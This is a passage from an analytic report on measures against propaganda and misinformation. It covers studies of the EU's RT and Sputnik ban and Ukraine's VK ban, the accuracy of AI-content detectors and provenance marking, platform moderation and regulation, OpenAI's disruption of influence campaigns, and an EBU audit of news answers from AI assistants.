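Other Twitter accounts did not make up for the loss of RT and Sputnik. Caesmann and colleagues looked at roughly 1,360 users, in and outside the EU, who had tweeted in Russia's favour on at least four of the last eight days before the ban. Those in the EU cut their pro-Russia tweets by 14.5 per cent. They were as likely as before to post something pro-Russia on a given day, but they posted less of it. The most active accounts did not receive more likes, replies and retweets for their pro-Russia tweets either. The Russian state news agency TASS showed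 no clear change, though two weeks is a short time to reorganise a propaganda effort.

### RT and Sputnik as agenda-setters

Tweets that cited RT or Sputnik fell by about 68 per cent in the EU, but only 356 users in the sample had posted any. Nearly all of the overall decline came from tweets that never mentioned the outlets, and users could still have posted those after the ban.

Caesmann and colleagues explain this by agenda-setting, meaning influence over which subjects people discuss. RT and Sputnik supplied stories and arguments that others could paraphrase with little effort. Sympathisers could also tell from the brands which version of events the Kremlin endorsed. To test this explanation, the researchers listed the outlets' five most frequent topics for each day and counted how often users tweeted about them. Before the ban, 8.1 per cent of EU users' tweets touched on one of the day's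 five topics. After it, that share fell by 1.4 percentage points, or 17 per cent, relative to users outside the EU, while the number of topics per tweet stayed the same.

The evidence is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The outlets may also have widened the gap by turning towards countries where people could still read them and choosing topics that interested British users more. Fear is another possible cause, since the decline came mostly from active users whose posts had attracted many reactions, and they may have worried that they would be next. The cause matters for policy. If other users relied on the outlets for material, removing the outlets has effects well beyond their own audience. But a government would be getting the same result by discouraging its own citizens from speaking freely if the announcement frightened people into silence.

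### Why the 2024 version found a short-lived effect

An earlier version of the paper was much less favourable to the ban. In that version of *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024) concluded that the ban's effect had faded within days and that the most active suppliers of pro-Russia content may have stepped in to replace the banned outlets. The revision by Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2025), under the same title, no longer reported evidence of replacement.

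| | June 2024 | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 775,616, English only | 677,780 | 677,780 |
| Users | 133,276 | 146,633 | 146,633 |
| Measure of slant | Similarity to Russian and Ukrainian government tweets | Labels from a language model | Labels from a language model |
| Comparison | EU with non-EU users | EU with non-EU users | The same, plus the triple difference |
| Main result | Average slant fell, then recovered | 10.9% fewer pro-Russia tweets on days when users were active | 21.7% fewer among connected users, 13.6% fewer overall |
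| Other suppliers | About 50 of the most active may have posted more | No replacement | No replacement |

The researchers changed their data before they changed the study design. In 2024 they kept only tweets in English, so their French and German users were people who discussed the war in a foreign language. Later versions drop this restriction, and the share of users living in the EU rises from 39 to about 60 per cent. Including French and German tweets makes the sample better suited to testing a ban on outlets that published in both languages.

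The new measure of slant probably matters less, because the 2026 version reaches the same conclusions when it repeats its main analyses with a similarity measure like the one from 2024. The statistical method may matter more. The 2024 version used ordinary linear regression on days when users tweeted, whereas the 2026 version uses a model that estimates percentage changes in counts. When the researchers used linear regression on only the days with tweets in the newer data, the fall in pro-Russia tweets almost disappeared, but it remained when they also included days without tweets.

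The 2024 evidence was also too weak to support the conclusion that the effect faded. Slant among users who had interacted with the outlets fell by 0.050 standard deviations in the first week and 0.034 in the second. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the effect may have faded or stayed the same. The reported fall of 63.1 per cent over both weeks is misleading too, because average slant was close to neutral to begin with, so even a tiny shift is a large percentage change.

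Only about 25 suppliers in the EU stepped in. The pro-Russia share of their tweets rose by about 15 percentage points compared with similar users elsewhere. This small, committed group could have posted more while the much larger group of regular suppliers in the 2026 version posted less.

The newer estimates deserve more weight, especially on whether others filled the gap, but their exact size is less reliable because it depends on France and on the choice of model. No version covers the third week, because the United Kingdom adopted its own ban on 18 March, which ended the comparison. Twitter later withdrew the free access that researchers had used to collect data.

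### Where the audience went

Substitution is easier to see when audiences have similar channels to switch to. On 11 March 2022 YouTube announced its own worldwide ban on Russian state media, separate from the EU's. In *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, Golovchenko, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) counted more than 12 million comments on 40 Russian-language channels. Comments on the banned channels dropped from 12,517 a day to 23. Comments on ten other pro-Kremlin channels rose from 1,199 a day before the invasion to 2,513 after the ban, and people who had commented on the banned channels more than doubled their activity on these ten.

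Even if the ban caused all of that rise, the rise made up for only about a tenth of the lost comments. The war probably caused some of it, since the lower figure dates from before the invasion. But the ten channels all had more than 100,000 subscribers, and viewers may also have moved to smaller channels or other platforms. The researchers did not estimate the net effect, and they describe the substitution as a pattern without claiming that the ban caused it. They also did not determine where the commenters were, so the figures combine Russian speakers in Russia and abroad.

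Santos Okholm, Ebrahimi Fard and ten Thij (2024), in *Blocking the information war?*, followed 492 public Facebook groups in nine Western European countries for three months before and after the EU ban. The groups regularly shared far-right, anti-vaccine or conspiracy material. Links to RT and Sputnik fell sharply after the ban. Links to other pro-Russian sites did not replace them, although links to a few of those sites increased slightly.

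The groups also shared many links to Telegram, where the results were less favorable to the ban. Among the 50 Telegram channels they linked to most, the number spreading pro-Russian falsehoods about Ukraine rose from 7 to 14. The article's abstract reports an increase in links to alternative platforms, but its results section reports that these links were high throughout and did not rise. The study had no comparison group outside the EU, and the invasion would have drawn attention to pro-Russian channels even without the ban.

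RT and Sputnik have worked to get round the ban. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Catch Me If EU Can* found 308 links to mirror sites (copies of a blocked site at a new address), duplicate accounts and podcasts in the outlets' 2024 posts on X and Telegram. Accounts in German, French, Spanish and English posted many more of these links than accounts in Serbian, Arabic or Portuguese, whose main audiences live where the outlets are not blocked. At least 34 RT Arabic journalists ran Telegram channels that people in the EU could still follow. Some podcasts did not mention Sputnik in their titles or descriptions, so listeners might not know they were Sputnik's.

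These links show that a determined reader can find RT, but nobody counted how many people followed them. The Twitter study found that even users close to the outlets posted less. The committed audience therefore seems to have been less persistent, at least in the first weeks, than the hypothetical viewers of Moscow television, who all found another way to watch.

### Ukraine's ban on VKontakte

An earlier, larger ban in Ukraine had already tested whether the effects of a ban last. In May 2017 Ukraine ordered internet providers to block VKontakte (VK), a Russian social network that was the country's second most visited social media platform after YouTube, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Ukraine fights Russian propaganda with censorship* (2022). It remained legal to reach VK through a virtual private network (VPN).

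*Fighting Propaganda with Censorship* (Golovchenko, 2022) examines Ukraine's ban on the Russian social network VKontakte. It compares users who lived up to 50 kilometres north of Crimea with users in Crimea, where Russia was in control and the ban did not apply. Activity in the two groups had followed similar trends before the ban. Golovchenko reports in *The Journal of Politics* (2021) that at least 90 per cent of users in the blocked area were still logging in a month later, but they posted far less. Pro-Russian users cut back as much as pro-Ukrainian users. He concludes that the extra seconds it took to connect affected activity more than users' politics did.

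He expects such a ban to reduce activity if it actually slows access, if people can switch to a similar service and if the banned service is already well known. The third condition matters because banning a little-known service can advertise it, as the warning about the Narva Telegram channel did. The VK ban met all three conditions. In the two weeks after the announcement, VK lost 3.7 million users in Ukraine and Facebook gained 2.2 million, according to DFRLab's *VK Vanishing in Ukraine?* The availability of a substitute helped the government because people wanted a social network and did not much mind whose it was. A reader who values RT for its point of view has no equivalent of Facebook to move to, and may look for a channel that shares that view.

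Dek, Kononova and Marchenko's longer study, *The Effects of Banning the Social Network VK in Ukraine*, followed more than 300,000 profiles until June 2018. Daily posts fell from 101,000 to 38,000, then by about another 10,000 in April 2018, according to Euromaidan Press' *Two important results of Ukraine’s ban of VKontakte Russian social network* (2019). About two-thirds of private personal accounts stopped posting, but only 39 of the 467 accounts that posted about ideology did. The ideological accounts' average number of friends rose from 197 to 501, while a typical user's rose from 195 to 217. Several groups of pro-Ukrainian posts disappeared, and pro-Russian posts made up a larger share of the rest.

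Some of that shift occurred because less political users left, which made the average user more political without anyone changing their mind. The share of profiles from areas outside the Ukrainian government's control, where VK was still open, also roughly doubled, from 8 to 15 per cent. For the total number of pro-Russian posts to stay the same, their share of VK posts would have had to rise to about 2.7 times its former level. The ban therefore probably reduced pro-Russian posting overall, but the remaining users saw fewer opposing views and had more contact with one another.

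Both Ukrainian studies can be right. Golovchenko measured how much ordinary users posted, including those with ties to Russia. In the longer study, the accounts that stayed belonged to a few hundred people who were there for politics. This suggests that, for a minority-language audience, a block works much better on casual viewers than on the small group who most want the banned source.

### What the ban cost in trust

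Bans may also affect how people see the governments that impose them. In July 2025 Caesmann and colleagues surveyed 900 people in Germany, France and Italy online through Prolific. Everyone read short texts about EU humanitarian and financial aid to Ukraine, and a randomly chosen half also read about the ban on RT and Sputnik. Everyone then rated how well the EU protects free speech and media independence.

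People who had read about the ban gave ratings 0.09 standard deviations lower, equivalent to an average person moving from the 50th to about the 46th percentile. The result is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level and the researchers designed the survey to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Ratings for free speech were clearly lower, but ratings for media independence were not. Trust in national governments and EU institutions did not change measurably.

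The fall was concentrated among the 182 people who placed themselves in the political centre. The researchers had not planned that comparison, and the 87 right-wing participants were too few to show much.

It is also unclear whether this should count as damage. A person who learns that the EU has banned two news outlets and then rates its protection of free speech a little lower may just have a more accurate belief. Epistemic security would suffer if the doubt spread to reliable news and people accepted less of it, but the survey did not ask about that. The survey also did not single out people who followed the outlets, so it did not test the European Federation of Journalists' warning that the ban could backfire among them. It did not include Russian speakers in the Baltic states, who may react more strongly because Sputnik Latvia already presents restrictions on Russian media as evidence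 of hostility to them.

### Posts, beliefs and named outlets

None of these studies measured what people believed. Someone who tweets less in Russia's favour may have changed their mind, run out of material or decided to keep quiet. The experiment on Facebook feeds cut exposure by far more, and for longer, without measurably changing beliefs. A fall of 13.6 per cent in pro-Russia tweets over two weeks is unlikely to have changed beliefs more, although people's opinions may be easier to influence in the first days of a war than during an American election campaign.

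RT and Sputnik were also unusually easy targets for a ban, because they had known owners, known addresses and a recognisable brand, and the EU could treat them as instruments of a foreign state at war. Some of the wider effect on Twitter may have depended on that brand, if sympathisers relied on it to know which stories to repeat. An anonymous website or new account has no such brand, so removing it would probably have little effect on what others post, and its owner can replace it within hours. A government would also find it much harder to justify a similar ban on a domestic outlet. The General Court case concerned a foreign state's propaganda for a war, and most of the falsehoods people encounter come from other sources.

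## Detecting and removing AI-made falsehoods

RT and Sputnik were known organisations, so the EU could ban them without ruling on anything they published. Most false posts on social media come from accounts that no government has listed, so platforms have to deal with them one at a time. A platform has to find suspicious posts, decide what, if anything, is wrong with them, remove, demote or label them, and hear appeals. Software can do much of the finding and deciding, but its errors determine how many true posts are removed along with the false ones.

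### Whether AI made it and whether it is true

Discussions of detection often confuse whether AI made a post with whether the post is false. A program that recognises AI content tests only whether AI made it. A genuine photograph of a flood is misleading if the caption names the wrong country, and an AI-made chart of Estonia's pension rates may be accurate.

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) measures how often the answers differ. It uses data from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. The data cover more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts in which the note called an image or video misleading.

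| What was misleading | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real material in a misleading context | 60% | 76% |
| Edited material | 23% | 9% |
| AI-made material | 16% | 13% |

About five in six of these misleading images were not made with AI, so even a perfect AI detector would have missed them. Chrysidis and colleagues tested six detectors, and the most sensitive caught 70 per cent of the AI images. At that rate, it would catch about 11 per cent of all the misleading images.

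The true AI share is probably higher, because the data include only posts that somebody recognised as misleading. The measured share was also rising, especially for video. AI images were about 1.6 times as common among the most popular 1 per cent of posts as in the whole collection, so they may account for around a quarter of the misleading images with the widest reach.

### Detectors outside the laboratory

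A detector is a program that learns from examples of real and AI-made material to recognise the traces that image, video or text generators leave behind. A new generator may leave different traces. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty detectors on images from ten generators released between December 2022 and May 2026. The best detector available at the time was right 99.5 per cent of the time on images from 2022 generators and 76 per cent of the time on those from 2026. Most of the others did little better than guessing on the newest images.

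Three teams tested detectors on material that people had posted online. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, used items that journalists, fact-checkers and social media users had flagged in 2024 as possible fakes. Chrysidis and colleagues compared AI images from X with genuine images posted with misleading captions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, collected deepfakes (material in which AI has invented or altered a person's face) from platforms such as TikTok and YouTube.

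| Test | Material | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Video | 78% (best commercial detector) |
| Chandra and colleagues | Audio | 89% (best commercial detector) |
| Chandra and colleagues | Images | 82% (best commercial detector) |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Images | 58–70% (six systems) |
| Yang and colleagues | Video | 69% (a detector that scored 99% in the laboratory) |

Chandra and colleagues tested detectors on hard cases that people had been unable to settle by eye. They estimate that trained analysts are right at least 90 per cent of the time, and no commercial product matched that. The products' accuracy score on audio is also inflated, because the analysts used commercial detectors to help label some of the clips. Detectors improved when the researchers retrained them on recent real cases, so a company that keeps updating its product will do better than the free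 versions that academics usually test.

The figures for images are already out of date. In tests by Chrysidis and colleagues, every system detected a smaller share of AI images from late 2025 than from early 2023, and one system's detection rate fell from 75 to 39 per cent. The systems' rate of false alarms on genuine images hardly changed.

AI-written text may now be easier to detect than AI-made pictures. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested detectors on 1,992 passages written by people and on AI versions of them, and the best commercial product mislabelled almost none of either. The passages came from a research collection, not a live platform.

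### What people can see for themselves

People are worse than the better detectors at identifying AI-made content. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 studies. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants in total, the researchers were not confident that people did better than chance. In one study, people who knew their conversation partner might be a chatbot judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for people who had not been told.

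*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) notes that several studies suggest people are biased towards accepting material as authentic. Three kinds of training all made people better at spotting AI-made faces in a 2025 experiment described in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026).

Human reviewers would be a good check on software if the two made different mistakes. The same article cites a 2022 study by Groh and colleagues, which found that they do make different mistakes, and that crowds shown the software's judgement could do better. With newer AI video, however, people and software seem to make many of the same mistakes. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers took the first frame of 1,830 real videos and had AI generate what happened next. The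 AI videos that misled people were also difficult for the detectors. They showed scenes such as disasters, where a quick answer matters most.

### Why most flagged posts can be true

Accuracy figures are a poor guide to how many true posts a platform would remove, because true posts greatly outnumber false ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 posts are false, and a detector is right about 95 per cent of the false posts and 95 per cent of the true ones, it flags 95 of the 100 false posts and 495 of the 9,900 true ones. About 84 per cent of the 590 flagged posts are therefore true.

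In general, if m is the share of posts that the detector is looking for, h the share of those that it catches, and a the share of all other posts that it flags by mistake, then

wrong flags as a share of all flags = (1 − m)a / [(1 − m)a + mh]

The table applies this to the invented detector and to two real AI-image detectors. The best commercial image detector in the tests by Chandra and colleagues caught 71 per cent of the fakes, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, calculated from its published scores. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, caught 55 per cent of the AI images from X and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the genuine ones.

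| Detector | m = 1% | m = 5% | m = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented detector, right 95% of the time | 84% wrong | 50% wrong | 14% wrong |
| Best commercial image detector | 58% wrong | 21% wrong | 4% wrong |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% wrong | 84% wrong | 45% wrong |

GPT-5-mini had the highest overall accuracy of the six systems that Chrysidis and colleagues tested. Half of their test images were AI-made, and 79 per cent of its flags were correct. On a feed where 1 per cent of images are AI-made, about 4 per cent of its flags would be correct.

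Suppose the platform removes everything that the hypothetical detector flags, and readers accept 60 per cent of true posts and 30 per cent of false ones. Each reader who would have seen all 10,000 posts avoids about 29 false beliefs and loses 297 true ones. The information score still rises slightly, from 59.1 points to just under 60, because it is calculated as a share of the posts that remain. The higher score does not help a reader who needed one of the removed posts.

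Human review greatly reduces wrongful removals. If reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time check all 590 flagged posts, the platform removes about 86 false posts and 50 true ones, so 37 per cent of its removals are wrong, compared with 84 per cent without review. If successful appeals then restore half of those true posts, 25 stay down. This calculation assumes that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the software's, which the test of crisis videos gives reason to doubt.

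Platforms can also raise m by checking only posts that users have reported or that are spreading fast. On the five risky subjects that Science Feedback sampled on TikTok, a quarter of posts were false. At that rate, the hypothetical detector would be wrong about only 14 per cent of the posts it flagged. A detector is therefore much more useful for choosing which posts a person should review next than for removing posts from an ordinary feed.

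### Marking AI content at the source

Provenance marking records how a file was made when it is created, rather than inferring it later. The mark can be a watermark or signed metadata. A watermark is a signal that the generator hides in the image, sound or text, which a matching program can later recognise. Signed metadata is a record attached to the file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change to the record. Google puts its SynthID watermark in content from its models, and OpenAI attaches signed Content Credentials to its images.

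A mark is strong evidence that content was made with AI, but unmarked content may also be AI-made. Hashmi and colleagues explain that marking works only for companies that choose to do it, and that content from many freely downloadable models has no mark. Ordinary file processing can also strip metadata. A mark doesn't show whether the content is true.

Signed metadata may be more useful to a supply strategy. A broadcaster can sign its own footage so that viewers who find a clip elsewhere can check where it came from. This does not require people who make false content to cooperate.

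Hashmi and colleagues propose a way to certify unsigned images as genuine. Their program tries to recreate an image with each known generator. If any of them can reproduce it closely, the program gives no verdict, because AI could have made the image. If none can, it certifies the image. The error limit is set so that at most 1 per cent of AI images should be certified. Under the same limit, most existing detectors could certify almost no genuine images.

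However, the program gives no verdict on most images, and the share it can judge shrinks as generators improve. It could certify 37 per cent of 3,000 Reddit images when it used a generator from 2022, but fewer than 3 per cent with generators from 2024. It also needs about 12 seconds per image for each generator, so it suits a newsroom or a court better than a social media feed.

### The EU's transparency duties

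Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can read. People and organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-written or AI-edited text on matters of public interest, must disclose this, according to the law firm Houthoff's *AI Act*. A separate amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed a few obligations but left most in force, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026).

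The postponed duties included marking AI-made content, which systems already on the market had to do by 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The European Commission published its final guidelines on 20 July, and a voluntary code of practice sets out practical steps (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to measure whether companies comply.

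The duty to disclose AI-written text does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exempts newspapers that use AI for drafting. It would probably also exempt an outlet whose editor accepted an AI-written article submitted under the name of a journalist who did not exist.

### What platforms do about false posts

Most large platforms have become less willing to judge whether posts are true. X relies mainly on Community Notes. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with user notes like X's, although it kept professional fact-checkers in other countries at the time. In September 2025 YouTube's parent company said it would let creators return if they had been banned under COVID-19 and election rules that it had since dropped. TikTok kept its fact-checkers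 and added user notes in the United States.

User notes let many people share the judging, but they are slow. In the data from X, the typical misleading image or video had been online for 8 to 12 hours before anyone proposed a note. Raters agreed on at least one note for only 28 to 36 per cent of the posts. AI-made videos got their first note later than other misleading videos, but raters agreed on a note for them more often, perhaps because visible flaws gave raters something definite to check.

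Chrysidis and colleagues cite an early internal test in which people who saw a note on a misleading post were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or repost it. An analysis done after X had introduced notes everywhere found no significant fall in engagement, probably because the notes appeared too late.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections, public health and civic debate. It does not make false content illegal. When platforms remove a post, they must give the user reasons, handle any complaint and let the user take the dispute to an outside body. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million, against X for misleading verification badges, a poor archive of advertisements and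 obstacles for researchers, not for its handling of particular false posts.

The duty to give reasons and hear complaints may matter more for epistemic security than the fines do, because it is the only part of the process that can restore true posts. It depends on users noticing the removal and caring enough to object. Demotion is harder to notice, since the post stays up but reaches fewer people.

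### What removal achieved

After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. Stefan McCabe and colleagues tracked more than 500,000 active American users and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that less misinformation circulated afterwards. People who had followed the removed accounts also shared less of it, and many other accounts that had spread misinformation left Twitter voluntarily. The researchers could not say how much of the fall the removals had caused, because the attack itself changed what people were posting that week.

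The decline among followers resembles what happened on Twitter after the EU banned RT and Sputnik. In both cases, removing prominent sources seems to have left other people with less to repeat.

Facebook had a more disappointing result when it began removing false claims about vaccines during the pandemic, along with some of the pages and groups that spread them. David Broniatowski and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2023 that Facebook had removed some anti-vaccine content, but total engagement with such content had not fallen. The remaining content was more misleading, more politically polarised and more likely to appear in users' feeds. Facebook had also removed some content that supported vaccination.

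The researchers blamed the platform's design, which gives motivated people many pages, groups and feeds where they can meet again. When some are removed, people can substitute others on the same site. A network of committed users can survive losing many posts, whereas Twitter removed many of the most prolific accounts at once.

Neither study measured beliefs, so both describe exposure at best. The 2020 experiment on Facebook feeds did measure beliefs and found no detectable change in them, although exposure to untrustworthy sources fell sharply. Removal can clearly reduce how much false content circulates, at least when it targets whole accounts, but the evidence that it makes people's beliefs more accurate is much weaker.

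### Detection by the AI company

AI companies can detect some campaigns that platforms cannot, because they see what people ask their models to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed.

The Russian group ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, it recruited people in the region who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation. The group used ChatGPT to help write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings.

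In May 2026, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated the impact of the group's campaign 5 out of 6 and that of the Iranian campaign 4, on a scale where few campaigns rise above 2.

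The Iranian group invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles on the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The group also generated social media comments in batches, but the comments attracted few replies or likes.

Members of the Russian group gave themselves away by using ChatGPT to report to their bosses (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*). The reports discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, which led OpenAI to conclude that the group controlled the center and was not just watching it. An AI detector would have found little, because the center's unwitting employees had written most of what it published. Fact-checkers might have found nothing wrong with much of it either. A company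 that can see the planning does not have to determine whether the content is AI-made or false, the two questions that detectors struggle to answer.

This kind of detection has limits. The Iranian articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign lasted more than a year. OpenAI did not name the outlets, so their readers cannot know which articles to doubt. Each company also sees only how its own product is used. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), warned that such campaigns seldom stay on one platform. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) reports that Iranian state propagandists have also used Claude, a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

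Closing accounts takes away a tool but leaves the organisation in place. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that in August 2026 it had already closed a group of Russian accounts promoting a different self-described community of experts. The company said that the October campaigns closely resembled those from before AI, and that AI had made some of the work easier.

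The impact ratings describe how far the stories travelled. DiResta notes that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but that their effect on public opinion is still uncertain. An official denial shows that a government thought a rumour was spreading, but it also tells people about the rumour, as the warning about the Narva Telegram channel did. Whether residents of La Paz believed the denial depended on how much they already trusted their government, and closing ChatGPT accounts could not change that trust.

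### Fewer reviewers for smaller languages

Every step of moderation is harder in a small language. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language. In its first such report, in late 2023, X listed about 2,300 moderators who worked in English, 81 in German and one in Latvian.

A moderator who spends a minute on each post can check 480 posts in an eight-hour day. The hypothetical detector above would flag that many in a feed of about 8,100 posts. Any further flagged posts would either stay up unchecked or be removed without human review, and on an ordinary feed most of those removals would be mistakes.

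Russian is not an official language of the EU, so a platform can meet the reporting duty without stating how many of its moderators read Russian. The figures that regulators use to compare capacity therefore leave out moderation for the hundreds of thousands of Russian speakers in Estonia and Latvia. A Russian speaker in Narva may still be better served than a Latvian speaker, because Russian is a large language and platforms have other reasons to employ people who read it. But a moderator in another country can understand a Russian post about Estonian pensions without knowing whether it is true.

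Software has a similar weakness. In tests by Chandra and colleagues, retrained audio detectors were 7 percentage points less accurate on recordings in other languages than on English recordings. English made up 79 per cent of the material, and the figure pools more than forty languages, so accuracy in a language with few recordings could be considerably lower.

Text detectors can also mistake second-language writing for AI output. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly labelled an average of 61 per cent of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, probably because the writers used a narrower vocabulary. Products have improved since then, but a platform that applied a detector to Russian speakers writing in Estonian or Latvian could make similar errors.

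### Warnings that lower belief in true news

Labels and general warnings leave posts in place but try to make people less likely to believe them. Their main danger is that they can also make people doubt accurate information. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) reports an experiment with 1,305 people in which warnings about the threat of misinformation could make accurate news seem less credible. Media literacy messages that put the threat in proportion did not reliably prevent this.

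A larger study by Emma Hoes, Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues, published in 2024, gave a similar result. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but they also reduced belief in true ones.

A warning may improve discernment and still lower the information score, because most news is true. At the simulation's baseline, a one-point fall in acceptance of true news cancels out a 19-point fall for false news. A warning that makes people 10 points less likely to accept false news therefore raises the score only if it lowers acceptance of true news by less than about half a point. For the hypothetical audience whose news is 40 per cent propaganda, the limit is almost 7 points, so a warning could still help even if it also made people doubt some true news.

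Some warnings cast less doubt on accurate information. In American experiments that Katherine Clayton and colleagues published in 2020, a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Tags that marked a particular headline as disputed or false lowered belief in that headline, without a detectable effect on the true ones around it. The paper on the 2023 experiment also cites Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who found that people saw disinformation as less of a threat when a warning added that its dangers are easy to exaggerate. A lower sense of threat might protect trust in accurate news, but it is not the same as believing that news.

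Warnings on particular posts are the safest kind, but they require someone to check each post, which is the slowest and most expensive step of moderation. Labels for AI content don't require a fact-check, but they apply to true posts too. In 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested AI labels on 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The labels made people believe headlines less, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

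If such a label lowered acceptance by 10 points and appeared on the 9 per cent of news articles that AI may have helped to write, average acceptance of reliable news would fall by 0.9 points, more than half of the baseline break-even gain of 1.6 points. But the AI Act's exception for text with a responsible editor should keep the label off most of those articles. A Russian speaker who asks an AI assistant to translate the same articles would get AI-written text every time, and its accuracy would depend on the assistant.

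## How commercial AI assistants report the news

When an AI assistant answers a Russian speaker's question about the news, it writes a new text each time, and no editor sees it first. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest international studies of the quality of such answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, carried out the audit with the BBC and published it in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, graded answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

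### How the journalists graded the answers

The audit used 30 questions based on what people had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Most broadcasters translated them into their own language. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster asked the free version of every assistant these questions, with an instruction to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. This produced 2,709 graded answers. Some broadcasters added questions about national affairs, which brought the total to about 3,100, but the main results exclude the extra answers.

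The journalists judged whether the facts and quotations were accurate, whether the cited sources supported the claims, and whether readers could tell opinion from fact. They also judged whether the assistant had added opinions the broadcaster never expressed, and whether a non-expert would have enough context. On each point they recorded no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". The headline figure of 45 per cent is the share of answers with at least one significant issue.

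| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | about 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | about 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | about 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 14% |

Twenty per cent of answers had significant accuracy problems, and the rate varied little between assistants (18 to 22 per cent). Outdated information was a common cause. Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope in at least one answer. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law does not regulate it. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 per cent of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 per cent on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

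### What the 45 per cent figure means

Forty-five per cent of answers had at least one significant issue, and 20 per cent had a significant issue with accuracy. The remaining 25 per cent, more than half of the faulty answers, had significant problems with sourcing, context or the handling of opinions, but not with accuracy. Poor sourcing still matters, because readers cannot check a claim against a cited page that does not contain it.

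Part of the sourcing problem may come from the test. In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini attributed claims to a source without a link that supported the attribution, for example by writing "according to CBC News" above links to other organisations. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have been responding to the instruction to use the broadcaster's reporting, which few ordinary users would add. Among the other assistants, about 34 per cent of answers had a significant issue.

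The audit also measures errors per answer, and an answer usually makes several claims. If a typical answer makes ten claims and serious errors fall on them at random, a 20 per cent error rate for answers means that about 2 per cent of claims are seriously wrong. That would be less than the 5 per cent false share in the simulation by Acerbi and colleagues. But the assistants state all their claims in the same confident tone, so a reader may accept the false ones as readily as the true ones.

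The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result. The EBU wants AI companies to feature public broadcasters' work more prominently and to give publishers more control over its use, and a high error rate supports both demands. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), an Advanced Television article on the EBU's campaign, still quoted the 45 per cent figure in July 2026, more than a year after the test. Some of the journalists' objections were also strict. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE criticised ChatGPT for writing that a French politician lacked "experience" when the source had said "preparation".

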